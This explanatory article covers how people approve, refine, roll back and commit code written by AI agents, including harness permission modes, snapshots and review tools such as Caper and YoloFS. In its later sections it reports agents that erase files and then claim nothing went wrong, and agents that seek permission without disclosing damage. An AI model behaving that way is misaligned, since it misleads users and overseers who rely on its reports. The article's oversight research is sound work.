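# Human approval of behaviours written by code-generating agents

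## How code-generating agents work and where the user decides

A code-generating agent is an AI system that works in a loop. It writes some code, runs it or proposes to run it, reads the result and continues from there. Programmers use such agents to fix bugs and build features, and the same technique can produce programs that move a robot, steer a character in a video game or sort someone's files. Human approval is one way to govern these systems. The agent prepares a piece of code, the software around it pauses, and a user decides whether the code runs and whether to keep it. The code is a proposal until the user decides, and the point where the agent has to wait is called an approval step.

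Agents have spread furthest in programming. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that coding agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines. They estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent by late February 2026. Supervision in these projects ranges from developers approving each action by hand to developers setting the software to accept everything.

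### The model, the harness and the loop

A code-generating agent is built around a language model, a program that takes a text and produces a continuation of it. The model outputs only text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the actions requested in some of that text. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a request in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the values to use with it. The harness detects the request, runs the tool and includes the result in the next text it sends to the model.

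Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, break the loop into four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the history so far, which at the start is only the task description.
2. It searches the reply for tool calls and for a sign that the task is complete.
3. If the reply contains tool calls, the harness may ask the user for permission before it runs the sensitive ones.
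4. If the task is not complete, it adds the reply and the tool results to the history and begins again.

The user comes in only at step 3, and even there the question is optional.

A code-generating agent can work with very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose complete loop takes 18 lines. On each pass, Ark gets the next tool request from the model, runs the tool and records the output. It stops when the model requests the tool named "finish" or the loop reaches its limit. The model retains nothing between requests, so Ark rebuilds the whole context each time from the task, any project instructions, a summary of the files and searches so far, and the four most recent steps.

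A rule for the agent can be written into the model's instructions or enforced by the harness. While developing Ark, Valente noticed that the model occasionally wrote changes to files it had never read, so he added a line to the standing instructions requiring it to read a file first. A model can fail to follow such an instruction. Ark's limits on file access are instead enforced by the harness, which works on a temporary copy of the project, checks every path the model requests and refuses any path outside the copy, whatever the model outputs. The harness also enforces user approval. Before Ark changes anything in the copy, it displays the command it is about to run and the proposed patch (the lines to remove and the lines to add), and waits for the user's consent.

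Few people want to be asked a question at every step, so many harnesses attach a permission to each tool. Robbes and colleagues describe three settings: allow every use, ask the user case by case, or forbid the tool. A project might let the agent read files freely, require approval to write them, and block internet access.

### Actions and behaviours

Suppose a user asks an agent to move this month's invoices out of a crowded downloads folder. The agent could request the "move file" tool twelve times, once per invoice. Each of these twelve actions happens once, in a situation the user can inspect. Or the agent could write a short program that recognises invoices by their file names and moves every file that matches. That program is a behaviour, meaning generated code that makes a computer, a robot or a game character do something, once or repeatedly.

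Approving a program that runs only today differs little from approving a single action. The difference grows when the user keeps the program and schedules it for the first of every month. The program will then process files that did not exist when the user looked at it, and the agent that wrote it does not need to be running. By keeping the program, the user approves a whole series of events after seeing at most the first few.

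### Voyager, a loop without a user

The clearest published example of an agent that keeps its behaviours is Voyager, which plays Minecraft. The game has no fixed goal, and players gather materials to craft better and better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built the agent on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. Voyager is now a historical system, but its algorithm is short and complete, and no person takes part in it.

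The software first prompts GPT-4 for one short task, such as obtaining a wood log. The prompt contains the character's inventory, surroundings and health, the lists of tasks completed and failed, and the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. The software then searches a library of earlier programs and retrieves the five whose descriptions are most similar to a rough plan for the task. It includes them in a second prompt, and GPT-4 writes a new program, often by combining old ones.

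The program runs in the game immediately. Voyager collects any errors in the code and the messages that the game returns, such as a notice that two more planks are needed. A separate instance of GPT-4, acting as a critic, then receives the task and the character's state after the run, judges whether the task succeeded, and gives advice. After a failure, the code, messages, errors and advice go into the next attempt. Voyager records the task as failed after four unsuccessful attempts and moves on to another. When an attempt succeeds, Voyager adds the program to the library, where later programs can call it.

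In 2023, Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of items fell by 73%, more than when they removed any other kind of feedback. Someone or something has to judge when a program is good enough, and much of the loop's success depended on that judgement, even though a model made it.

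In the published pseudocode, the critic receives the task and the character's state but not the program, so a program that succeeded by luck would pass. The critic also could not see the screen, so the prompt that generates tasks excludes building, placing, planting and trading, whose success cannot be confirmed from text about the player's status. Even on tasks it could check, the critic made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence of a defeated spider. To have Voyager build a house and a portal, Wang and colleagues replaced the critic with people who looked at the structure and sent back corrections.

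A program also needs only one judgement of success to enter the library permanently. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out that Voyager has no mechanism for improving or removing a poor program once it has been added. *EvoSkill* (2026) traces the idea of a skill library from Voyager to Agent Skills, a format in which each skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that several harnesses can load. People still write most of these folders by hand, but EvoSkill generates them automatically by analysing an agent's failures.

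### The same loop with two approval steps

Putting a user into Voyager's loop takes two additions, one before the code runs and one before it enters the library.

| Stage | Voyager | Loop with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A model proposes it | The user states it |
| Code | A model writes it | A model writes it |
| Before the run | Nothing intervenes | **Approval step:** the user lets the code run, sends it back or rejects it |
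| Run | The code runs in the game | The code runs, if possible on a copy |
| Result | A critic model returns a verdict | The user looks at the result, with any automatic tests |
| Before storage | A verdict of success is enough | **Approval step:** the user keeps the code for later runs, or does not |

At these points the user can approve a proposal, so that it runs once or as a trial; refine it by sending it back with a correction; discard it and undo its changes; or commit it, so that it can run again without a new decision.

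The user should be asked for approval both before a program first runs and before it is stored. A program that deletes the wrong files does its damage on the first run, so asking only before storage is too late. Another program may work on the first run only because every invoice in the folder happens to have "invoice" in its name, then fail in March when a supplier names its files differently. The user is prompted to consider such later failures only when asked before storage.

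The user also has different information at the two steps. Before the first run, the user has the code or a description of it, but no result. In six of the ten tasks on which Valente tested Ark, the agent explored the project, proposed a patch, applied it and only then ran the tests. A user deciding on the patch when it was proposed would have had no test result for it. Before storage, the user has at least one result to look at, though it comes from circumstances that later runs may not share.

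### Where the idea came from

Long before language models existed, engineers studied how much a machine should do before a person steps in. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Later researchers know the report mostly for its ten-level scale, which runs from a human who does the whole job to a computer that acts alone. At the fifth level, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, as in today's approval steps. However, a single scale fits present agents poorly, because one agent can read files without asking, wait for consent before writing them, and have no internet access.

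A control system for a mechanical arm, under development at MIT in the same years, let the operator do something close to committing a behaviour. The operator entered a string of commands, ran it immediately to see whether it needed changes, and then saved it as a file that could be run again by pressing one button.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Several deal with wrong guesses by the software. It should be able to ask when it is uncertain what the user wants, be easy to stop, and let the user refine an imperfect result. Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then waited, asked or acted. When it acted, it filled in an appointment and left the user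 to edit and save it. If it asked and the user did not reply, it withdrew.

The choice between acting and waiting rests on a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *B* be the benefit of acting rather than waiting when the user does want it, and *L* the loss from acting rather than waiting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* exceeds the threshold

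*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *B*).

With invented numbers, if the benefit is 0.6 and the harm of an unwanted calendar window is 0.2, the software should act when *p* exceeds 0.25. If the harm is 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.6. LookOut's third option was to ask the user, for cases where it was less confident about their goal. The "allow", "ask" and "forbid" settings of a modern harness look like a cruder version of the same choice, which a person fixes in advance for each tool and the software doesn't compute for each case.

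The third source is end-user programming, in which people who are not professional programmers make programs for their own use, such as spreadsheet formulas, email filters and recorded macros. These users have long kept small behaviours that run again without their involvement. Because they built or recorded each one themselves, step by step, they had some idea of what was in it. A user of a code-generating agent instead receives the finished program and may not be able to read it.

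### Two promises and two worries

Approval is meant to make the agent predictable, since nothing runs or stays on the user's machine unless the user agrees to it. It is also meant to bring the agent's behaviour closer to what the user intends. A request such as "move the invoices" leaves out many details, which the user can supply after seeing a proposal.

One worry is that approval takes effort. Robbes and colleagues see the developer's freedom to work on something else as a key advantage of unsupervised tool use, and every approval step reduces that freedom. The other worry is that users will approve flaws they do not see. In one of Ark's ten test tasks, the model had to rename a function throughout a small program. It changed the definition and the visible test, but one module still used the old name. The visible tests passed, and Valente found the error only by running a second set of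 tests that the agent could not access.

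## The four decisions: approve, refine, discard, commit

Suppose a user asks an agent for a script that clears the downloads folder every night, and the agent writes one that deletes every file nobody has opened for 30 days. From then on, the script is in one of four states: *proposed*, *on trial* (the user has let it run but has not yet decided whether to keep it), *committed* or *discarded*. These states, and the user's decisions that move the script between them, form a state machine. At each decision, the harness has to save the information needed for the next one.

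```
version = the agent's first script for the request

repeat:
  PROPOSED   save the exact code and the request
             ask the user: approve, refine or discard?
             refine:  version = the agent's revision; start again
             discard: save the reason; stop as DISCARDED

  ON TRIAL   save a snapshot of everything the code may change
             run the saved version once
             save its output and a list of its changes
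             ask the user: commit, refine or discard?
             commit:  save the version, schedule and permissions;
                      stop as COMMITTED
             otherwise restore the snapshot
             discard: save the reason; stop as DISCARDED
             refine:  version = the agent's revision; start again
```

The harness must run the exact version it saved. If the agent could still edit the file after the user's answer, the script that runs might not be the one the user approved. The harness should also restore the snapshot before a revision. Otherwise, if the first trial deletes all the old files, the second version will find none to delete and look harmless. Saving the reason for a discard helps keep the agent from proposing the same script again.

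The pseudocode leaves out two paths. A user who wanted the job done only once can keep the changes without storing a program. After committing a behaviour, the user may also withdraw it or ask for a new version when a later run goes wrong.

### How far an approval reaches

The user reads the deletion script and agrees to a trial. This approval should expire after one call. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, a guide to the data company's agent, lists this among the usual choices: allow one call, allow the tool for the rest of the chat, always allow it on this machine, or reject the call.

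In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a "don't ask again" lasts until the session ends for file edits, while for shell commands it is permanent but covers only that command in that project. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the user approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session (OpenAI, 2026). The user can also add a command to a lasting list of approved commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex then writes a rule into the user's settings, and future runs skip the question.

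Approvals vary in breadth as well as duration. Claude Code's saved rules may contain an asterisk that stands for any text, so `git log *` allows one harmless command of the version-control program Git, while `git *` allows every Git command. Both products split joined commands before applying rules, so allowing `git add` does not allow `git add . && rm -rf /`, whose second command deletes everything it can reach.

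To clear a folder, an agent might write a one-line command that uses the program `find` with the option `-delete`. Claude Code does not let a general rule for `find` cover that option, and when the command also contains an asterisk, as in `'*.tmp'`, Manual mode prompts the user every time. But the agent could put the same line in a file called `clear-downloads.sh`, and the user could permanently allow the command that runs the file. Because rules match the text of the command, that permission would still apply after the code in the file was changed. Tying the permission to the exact code, as in the pseudocode, closes this gap, but the user is then asked again after every edit.

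This applies only to actions the user is asked to review, and the permission mode determines which ones those are. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions guide).

| Agent and mode | What happens without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reads files in the working folders |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands such as moving and copying |
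| Claude Code, plan | Reads, and runs commands that a second model approves where auto mode is available |
| Claude Code, auto | Runs everything, with a second model checking in the background |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Reads, uses tools approved in advance, and refuses nearly everything else |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Runs nearly everything |
| Codex, ask for approval | Reads and edits files in the current workspace and runs routine local commands |
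| Codex, auto-review | The same, with a second model judging requests to go further |
| Codex, full access | Edits any file on the computer and runs commands with network access |

Claude Code's most permissive mode still prompts the user before a few actions, including recognised deletions of critical folders, though the user can turn that prompt off. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless a setting changes this. OpenAI advises starting most tasks with "ask for approval", but that mode also lets the agent edit and run code inside the workspace. In the usual modes of both products, then, much code goes from proposed to on trial without the user deciding anything, and the user's first real chance to object comes after the code has run.

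A permission mode combines two settings that are easier to judge separately. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe them as what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Codex controls the first with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on files and network access, and the second with an approval policy. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI has removed the `--full-auto` option, which let the agent write inside the workspace without ever asking. Its replacement requires the user to specify each setting separately.

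The workspace boundary can matter more than the prompt. If the user starts Codex in a project folder, it has to ask before it changes the downloads folder, but if the user starts it in the downloads folder, that folder is the workspace, and under the standard preset Codex can edit files there without approval. However, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which include most people's downloads folders.

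### Where a correction enters

The trial deletes 140 files, including a signed lease that the user had not saved anywhere else. The harness restores the folder, and the user changes the plan by asking the agent to leave PDFs alone and move old files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. If the only mistake had been that the script checked when a file was last changed instead of when it was last opened, only the code would have been wrong. An agent that confuses the two cases may patch a line of code when it should revise the plan, or rewrite a sound plan to fix one line.

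In an early system described in *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 produced gestures for a mobile robot in stages. It first described how a person would act in the situation, then turned the description into a numbered procedure for the robot's head, wheels, lights and voice, and finally translated the procedure into code. When the user commented on the result, the system called GPT-4 again with the procedure, the code and the comment, and GPT-4 chose whether to revise the procedure and regenerate the code, or to change only the code. The comment "When you first see the person, nod at them" led it to revise the procedure.

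Mahadevan and colleagues tried each of four kinds of correction five times on each of three behaviours. Swapping the order of actions worked in all 15 attempts, repeating an action in 14 and inserting one in 13. Removing a capability, such as the light strip, worked in 11, and the failures tended to involve calls to functions that did not exist.

It is less clear whether refinement made the behaviours better. In a first study, one person refined ten behaviours for up to ten rounds each, and about thirty others rated videos of them. Ratings of the refined and unrefined versions differed significantly for only one of the ten. However, the raters had not given the corrections, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the person who did got what they wanted. In a second study, an experimenter refined the behaviours to resemble a professional animator's, and raters preferred the refined version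 in two cases and the unrefined one in none. The system could not learn a user's preferences over a longer period.

*Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction & Large Language Models* (Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to retain users' corrections to ARMAR-6, a humanoid robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. A model wrote Python statements one at a time. The robot carried out each statement immediately, and the model received the result before writing the next. If the user complained, a second model received the transcript of the whole interaction, identified the problem, explained what to do better next time and wrote an improved transcript. The system stored this version and gave it to the first model whenever someone made a similar request.

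In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, Bärmann and colleagues repeated each task ten times with the memory intact. On the unfamiliar instructions, the older model GPT-3.5 succeeded without help in 70% of runs when the system learned from corrections and in 43.3% when it did not. Learning from corrections also reduced user interventions before a success from 1.29 to 0.28. With GPT-4, the gain in unaided success was smaller, from 78.3% to 85%. Storing the failed interaction with the user's complaint worked worse than storing the improved version, because the model often repeated the old mistake even when the complaint was included. This is a good reason to keep the corrected behaviour and not only the correction.

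When a user commits a behaviour, it isn't always clear what they have agreed to keep. In one demonstration, the robot brings a sponge for cleaning the top of a fridge, the user adds that a ladder is needed too, and the robot fetches it. Having seen the improved behaviour, the user commits it by confirming the correction, and the robot updates its memory. In another example, the robot brings juice and a cup in two trips, and the user asks it to use both hands next time. The second model writes a transcript in which the robot does so, including made-up success messages and a thank-you, and this goes into memory. The user has approved the idea, but nobody has seen the robot try it. A correction can also change how the robot does other tasks. After the user told the simulated robot to put a block right into the corner, it also changed how it did later tasks involving corners. That was welcome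 there, but it would be less welcome if "leave PDFs alone" also stopped the agent from moving invoices when asked to.

Current coding agents accept corrections at the approval prompt. In Claude Code, the user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. After a no, the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason for refusing, and the model continues with it. After a yes, the action runs first, and the model receives the comment with the result. A user who answers "yes, but leave the PDFs" has therefore approved the script unchanged, and the PDFs are gone before the comment reaches the model. The options that grant lasting permission don't accept comments.

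Such a comment is part of the conversation, which the harness shortens when it grows too long. Anthropic warns that in auto mode a limit stated in conversation can be lost this way, and advises using a saved rule for any limit that has to last.

### What rollback restores

The second version of the script moves old files to a holding folder and leaves the PDFs where they are. The agent has also added a nightly report, and during the trial the script emails a list of the moved files to an address the user shares with colleagues, which it found in the computer's settings. The user discards this version. The harness then performs a rollback, restoring the state saved in the snapshot. This puts the files back but can't unsend the email.

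Even restoring the files depends on how the harness made its snapshot. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them by default after about 30 days. The checkpoints cover changes the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. Running a script is a shell command, so the undo menu would recover none of the downloads. It also doesn't reverse changes by most subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic describes checkpoints as quick recovery within a session and tells users to keep using version control for permanent history.

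*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a harness built around undo and compares two ways to provide it. The first saves the earlier state and restores it. For a database, this means leaving the transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees a clean return but may make other users wait. For files, the system uses Git, which cannot track anything outside the folder where it was set up and takes up a lot of space in large folders. The second has the model write another action that reverses the original. For the downloads script, the reverse action would move each file back to where it came from. This scales better but depends on the model writing the reversal correctly.

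A reverse action is harder to write than it sounds. In Patil and colleagues' example from the workplace chat service Slack, "delete message" reverses "send message" only if it deletes the right number of messages. Their harness could test a file operation by copying the folder into an isolated environment, running the action and its reversal there, and comparing the contents. For online services, it recorded whether a reversal had worked and used that record the next time. This allowed the model to be wrong once about each kind of action, and one mistake is enough to lose a lease that exists in only one copy.

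Restoring a snapshot cannot undo some actions, because they change things the harness doesn't control. A colleague may already have read a chat message before it is deleted. A refund is a new payment, and the original may already have triggered a fee or a delivery. Returning a robot arm to its starting position does not repair a glass it knocked over and broke.

Here Patil and colleagues fall back on what they call damage confinement, which means limiting in advance how much harm the worst run could do. A user might accept the risk that the agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but still deny it access to their bank account. The downloads script did not need the internet, so the user could have tried it in a sandbox like Codex's, which blocks network access by default. That would have stopped the email. Services can also offer a dry run, which shows the user what an action would do before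 they decide whether to allow it.

### Why committing is a separate decision

The third version drops the email. Its trial moves 96 files to the holding folder, and the user finds nothing missing. If the harness treated this trial as permission to run every night, it would ask the user one less question, but the user has judged only one run on one folder.

Patil and colleagues separate running from committing in their system. An action runs first, and the user then commits or undoes its changes. They argue that people can often judge a result more easily than the code that produced it. Committing here means keeping the effects of a run that has already happened. Keeping the program for later runs is a further step, and their argument does not extend to it, because later runs will have different inputs and share only the code with the first run.

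If a single button covers all four decisions, users can't accept the result without keeping the program. Their approval of one day's run also becomes permission for every later run. The scheduling features of current agents come close to this. Snowflake recommends that users start a new automation once with "Run now" and approve the tools it needs, after which future runs proceed without prompts. *Claude Scheduled Tasks*, a guide on the vendor site fast.io, gives the same advice for Claude's desktop app and recommends answering each prompt with "always allow". Users have already set the schedule when this trial run begins, so they commit to the automation first and use the trial to grant it permissions.

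An automation that reaches a prompt at two in the morning stalls because nobody is there to answer. Snowflake considers a stalled run safer than a runaway agent. A harness could avoid both problems by approving each action in the trial once, then listing the actions after the run and asking which to allow at night. For the third script, the only item on the list would be moving files from the downloads folder to the holding folder.

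The user also needs to know what they are committing. A scheduled task in Claude's desktop app is a written instruction, and the app starts a new session each time the task is due. The agent then works from the instruction again and may choose different commands from the ones the user watched. If the user instead gives the finished script to the operating system's scheduler, the same code runs every night with no model involved. The trial is therefore better evidence of what the script will do than of what the scheduled task will do. The scheduled task can adapt when something changes, which is sometimes what the user wants, but this makes the saved permissions more important than the trial.

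Neither arrangement determines when the program will run. If the computer sleeps through several scheduled times, Anthropic's app starts one catch-up run when it wakes, provided the missed time falls within the last seven days. Suppose the user goes away for five weeks and leaves the laptop closed. By the time they return, no file in the folder will have been opened for 30 days, so the catch-up run would move everything except the PDFs to the holding folder before the user had looked at any of it. The code would be doing what the user asked, and a trial on an ordinary evening would not reveal the problem. A snapshot from the trial would be weeks out of date, so each night's run needs a record of its own moves. A user who considers which nights would be different might think of the holiday, and can have the script count only days when the computer was in use before committing it.

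## What the user sees before deciding

A user can think of the holiday only if they know that the script selects files by when they were last opened. An approval prompt for `bash clear-downloads.sh` doesn't show this. The harness could also show the code, an explanation, examples, a trial on a copy of the folder, or a list of the files the trial moved.

| Form of the proposal | What the user can see | What stays hidden |
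|---|---|---|
| Raw command | Which program will run, and with which options | The code that the program calls, and the files it will touch |
| Marked-up code change | Every line the agent adds or removes | Mistakes in lines the agent left alone, and the data the code will meet |
| Plain-language explanation | What the agent is trying to do | Any difference between the explanation and the code |
| Tests or examples | The right result for particular inputs | What happens with all other inputs |
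| Trial run | How the behaviour looks in one situation | Effects that nobody watches, and other situations |
| Report of observed effects | Which files changed and which connections the program tried to make | Effects outside the recording, and what later runs will do |

### The command and its effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little a user can learn from a command. A user asks an agent to remove the files left over from the last build and compile the program again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program Make looks up "clean" in a project file called the Makefile and follows the instructions there. In one project, these instructions delete only the folder `build/`, which the second half of the command can recreate, but in another they delete the source code and the project's history. Even a user who knows Make well can't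 tell from the prompt which will happen, because the command is the same in both projects.

Such prompts have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Some describe confirmed harm, and others describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the harness approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the file. These figures can't be used to estimate how often prompts mislead people, because the collection contains only cases that somebody noticed and published.

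A longer command isn't necessarily more informative. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a single file. To make this one-word change, Codex requested permission for a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing it would have allowed such edits to any file.

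### Code changes and explanations

A diff, or marked-up code change, shows every change an edit makes to a file, whereas a shell command can call code that the approval prompt doesn't show. But a diff draws attention to the changed lines. When Ark renamed a function and overlooked one module, the mistake was in a line that hadn't changed, so a user who read only the diff would have found nothing wrong. If the agent proposes a new script, the diff shows the whole program, but this is little help to users who can't read code, and even those who can may still miss a mistake.

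An explanation is easier to read, but the model writes it separately from the code, and the two may not match. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues gave participants five AI-written programs for finding the most common pair of letters in a text. If two pairs were equally common, the program had to return the one that came first alphabetically. The comment at the top of one program described this rule, but the code didn't follow it. One participant chose that program and cited the comments as a key reason.

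An agent's explanation is poor evidence of what its code does, even when it is given after the code has run. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 68% of the reports of harm or attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An explanation can still help a user notice that the agent has misunderstood the request.

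Whichever form the harness uses, it must run exactly what it showed the user. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) therefore calls for trusted software to build the display from the action itself, not from the agent's description.

### Questions about examples

The harness can also ask the user what the program should do with a particular input before showing any code. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) presented a tool called TiCoder that does this, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried it with programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). TiCoder predates most of today's coding agents and produces one function at a time.

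Suppose the user wants a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then looks for the test that splits the candidates most evenly. If *a* candidates pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is

*s* = min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*).

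With ten candidate programs, a test that five pass scores 1, and TiCoder can rule out half the candidates whether the user says yes or no. A test that nine pass scores only 1/9. TiCoder might first ask the user whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The description doesn't settle this, and a user who had only two sequences in mind would say no. TiCoder then drops the candidates that accept it and asks another question, perhaps about "aa_bb". The user can also answer that the case is undefined or, in one version of the tool, supply the correct result. At the end, the user receives the approved tests and a ranked list of programs consistent with the answers.

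Asking the user whether to delete a PDF that nobody had opened for 40 days could have saved the lease before any trial of the downloads script. However, TiCoder's ranking would have favoured that question only if the candidates differed from one another in how they treated PDFs. When all the candidates share a mistake, a test that would expose it can't separate them, so it scores zero and goes to the bottom of the list.

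In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, 15 programmers judged AI-generated code with and without TiCoder. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), they judged it correctly about twice as often with the tool and reported less mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it measured whether people made better decisions, and few of the other systems in this section have been tested this way.

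Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger experiment without people, using four language models and two collections of Python problems. They used a known correct solution to answer the questions in the user's place. Within five questions, the share of problems where the tool's first choice of program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Since this simulated user never gave a wrong answer, real users would probably gain less. The method may also be impractical when the user can't judge the tests, for example because they depend on a complicated testing framework.

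*Intent Formalization* places TiCoder at the low-effort end of a range of methods for making a user's intention precise enough to check. In its example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share, and one question settles whether the result should keep duplicates. The approved tests remain after the code is finished and can be rerun after each later change. If the user commits the program, their answers about unusual cases stay with it.

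### Watching the program run

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested live programming, in which the editor shows the values a program computes beside each line of code and updates them as the code changes. Of the 17 participants, most of them students, eight had this display and the other nine had to run the code and read its output. Each participant worked on the letter-pair task and on a task with a table of data about dogs, choosing from five fixed suggestions for each.

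Participants failed to judge the suggestions correctly six times, all in the group without the display. Three times they accepted a wrong program, and three times they ran out of time before reaching a judgement. With so few people, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either task (*p* = .206). On the dog task, however, participants with the display spent significantly less of their time in the panel where they read the suggestions, a median of 14% compared with 30%.

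Of the three participants who accepted a wrong program, one never ran it. The other two each ran one suggestion on the sample text, where two letter pairs were equally common, and did not notice the tie. The run contained the evidence they needed, but they had to know where to look. A live display shows the tie on the screen without extra work, but only if the sample text contains one.

With robots, the user can often judge the movement instead of reading the code. *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling a group of robots with hand gestures. The user demonstrates a gesture and says what the robots should do in response, and a model writes the code. The model's instructions forbid it to ask the user for feedback on the code. The software checks that the code compiles, while the user watches the behaviour in a simulator and asks for changes until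 it looks right. Live operation begins only after the user is satisfied with the simulation.

The system includes a simulator because the generated behaviour does not always match what the user described. The behaviour was close enough to a hand-made reference in 91.4% of 270 benchmark trials, but this fell to 68.75% when the task was to create a new shape and the description was not fully detailed. In one demonstration, an operator asked during a simulated operation for two new ways of stretching the robots' formation by gesture, then noticed that both gestures had the same effect. The operator said so in ordinary language, and the model fixed the problem by changing one line of code. The correction took 25 seconds, and the operator did not need to read the program.

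This worked because the fault was visible. An operator watching a formation would not see a mistake in code for a situation that doesn't arise during the trial. The operators also saw the whole group from above, which Nazzari and colleagues consider highly unlikely in real use. Three operators completed all 18 of their simulated runs, which shows they could control the robots, but the experiment did not measure how many faulty behaviours they would have caught.

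### Reports of observed effects

A script that moves files gives the user almost nothing to watch, so the harness has to record what it does. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS does this with staging, which means it stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts the changes. The agent still works with the files as usual. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent has added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user then commits the changes or aborts the session, neither of which the agent can do. As in Patil and colleagues' system, committing keeps the results of a run but does not save the program for later use.

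YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of what changed, so it can undo its own mistakes. Staging can't protect a secret that a program has already read, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files. For example, a malicious software library used by a project might try to read the user's login key during a build. A prompt about the command would show only the build, but YoloFS pauses when the library tries to read the key and shows the user the file and the operation.

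In 11 test tasks, a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Codex, working without YoloFS, asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox to finish the tasks, but did not mention the damage in its prompts. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks, but accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took for normal deployment. The deletion was still staged, so a user could have rejected it. No users took part, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have.

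On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Codex also averaged 0.4, because it allows most work inside its sandbox without asking. These counts include only interruptions that stop the agent from continuing, so they exclude the final review of the staged changes, which could take longer than the prompts it replaces.

Wu and colleagues use a similar report to decide on each command. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

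1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works, with the network switched off.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records what the command does, without yet giving the output to the agent.
3. It reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, the report includes a diff.
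4. A permission classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the classifier allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could easily cause harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks with Caper, 19.7% with no approval, and 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. The highest rate was for YoloFS, which was tested without the final user review it depends on. But the agent safely completed only 48.6% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% without approval, and more of its runs ended with it declining the task or pausing for the user.

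A second experiment was a better test of the report itself. Each of 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but with a harmless program behind the command. The experiment could therefore measure both the catch rate, the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer stops, and the false rejection rate, the share of sound proposals it stops. With the report, Caper's classifier had a catch rate of 84.3% and a false rejection rate of 1.0%. Without the report, the same model rejected 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to reduced harm but left the false rejection rate at 61.8%, so the drop to 1.0% came from showing the classifier what had actually happened.

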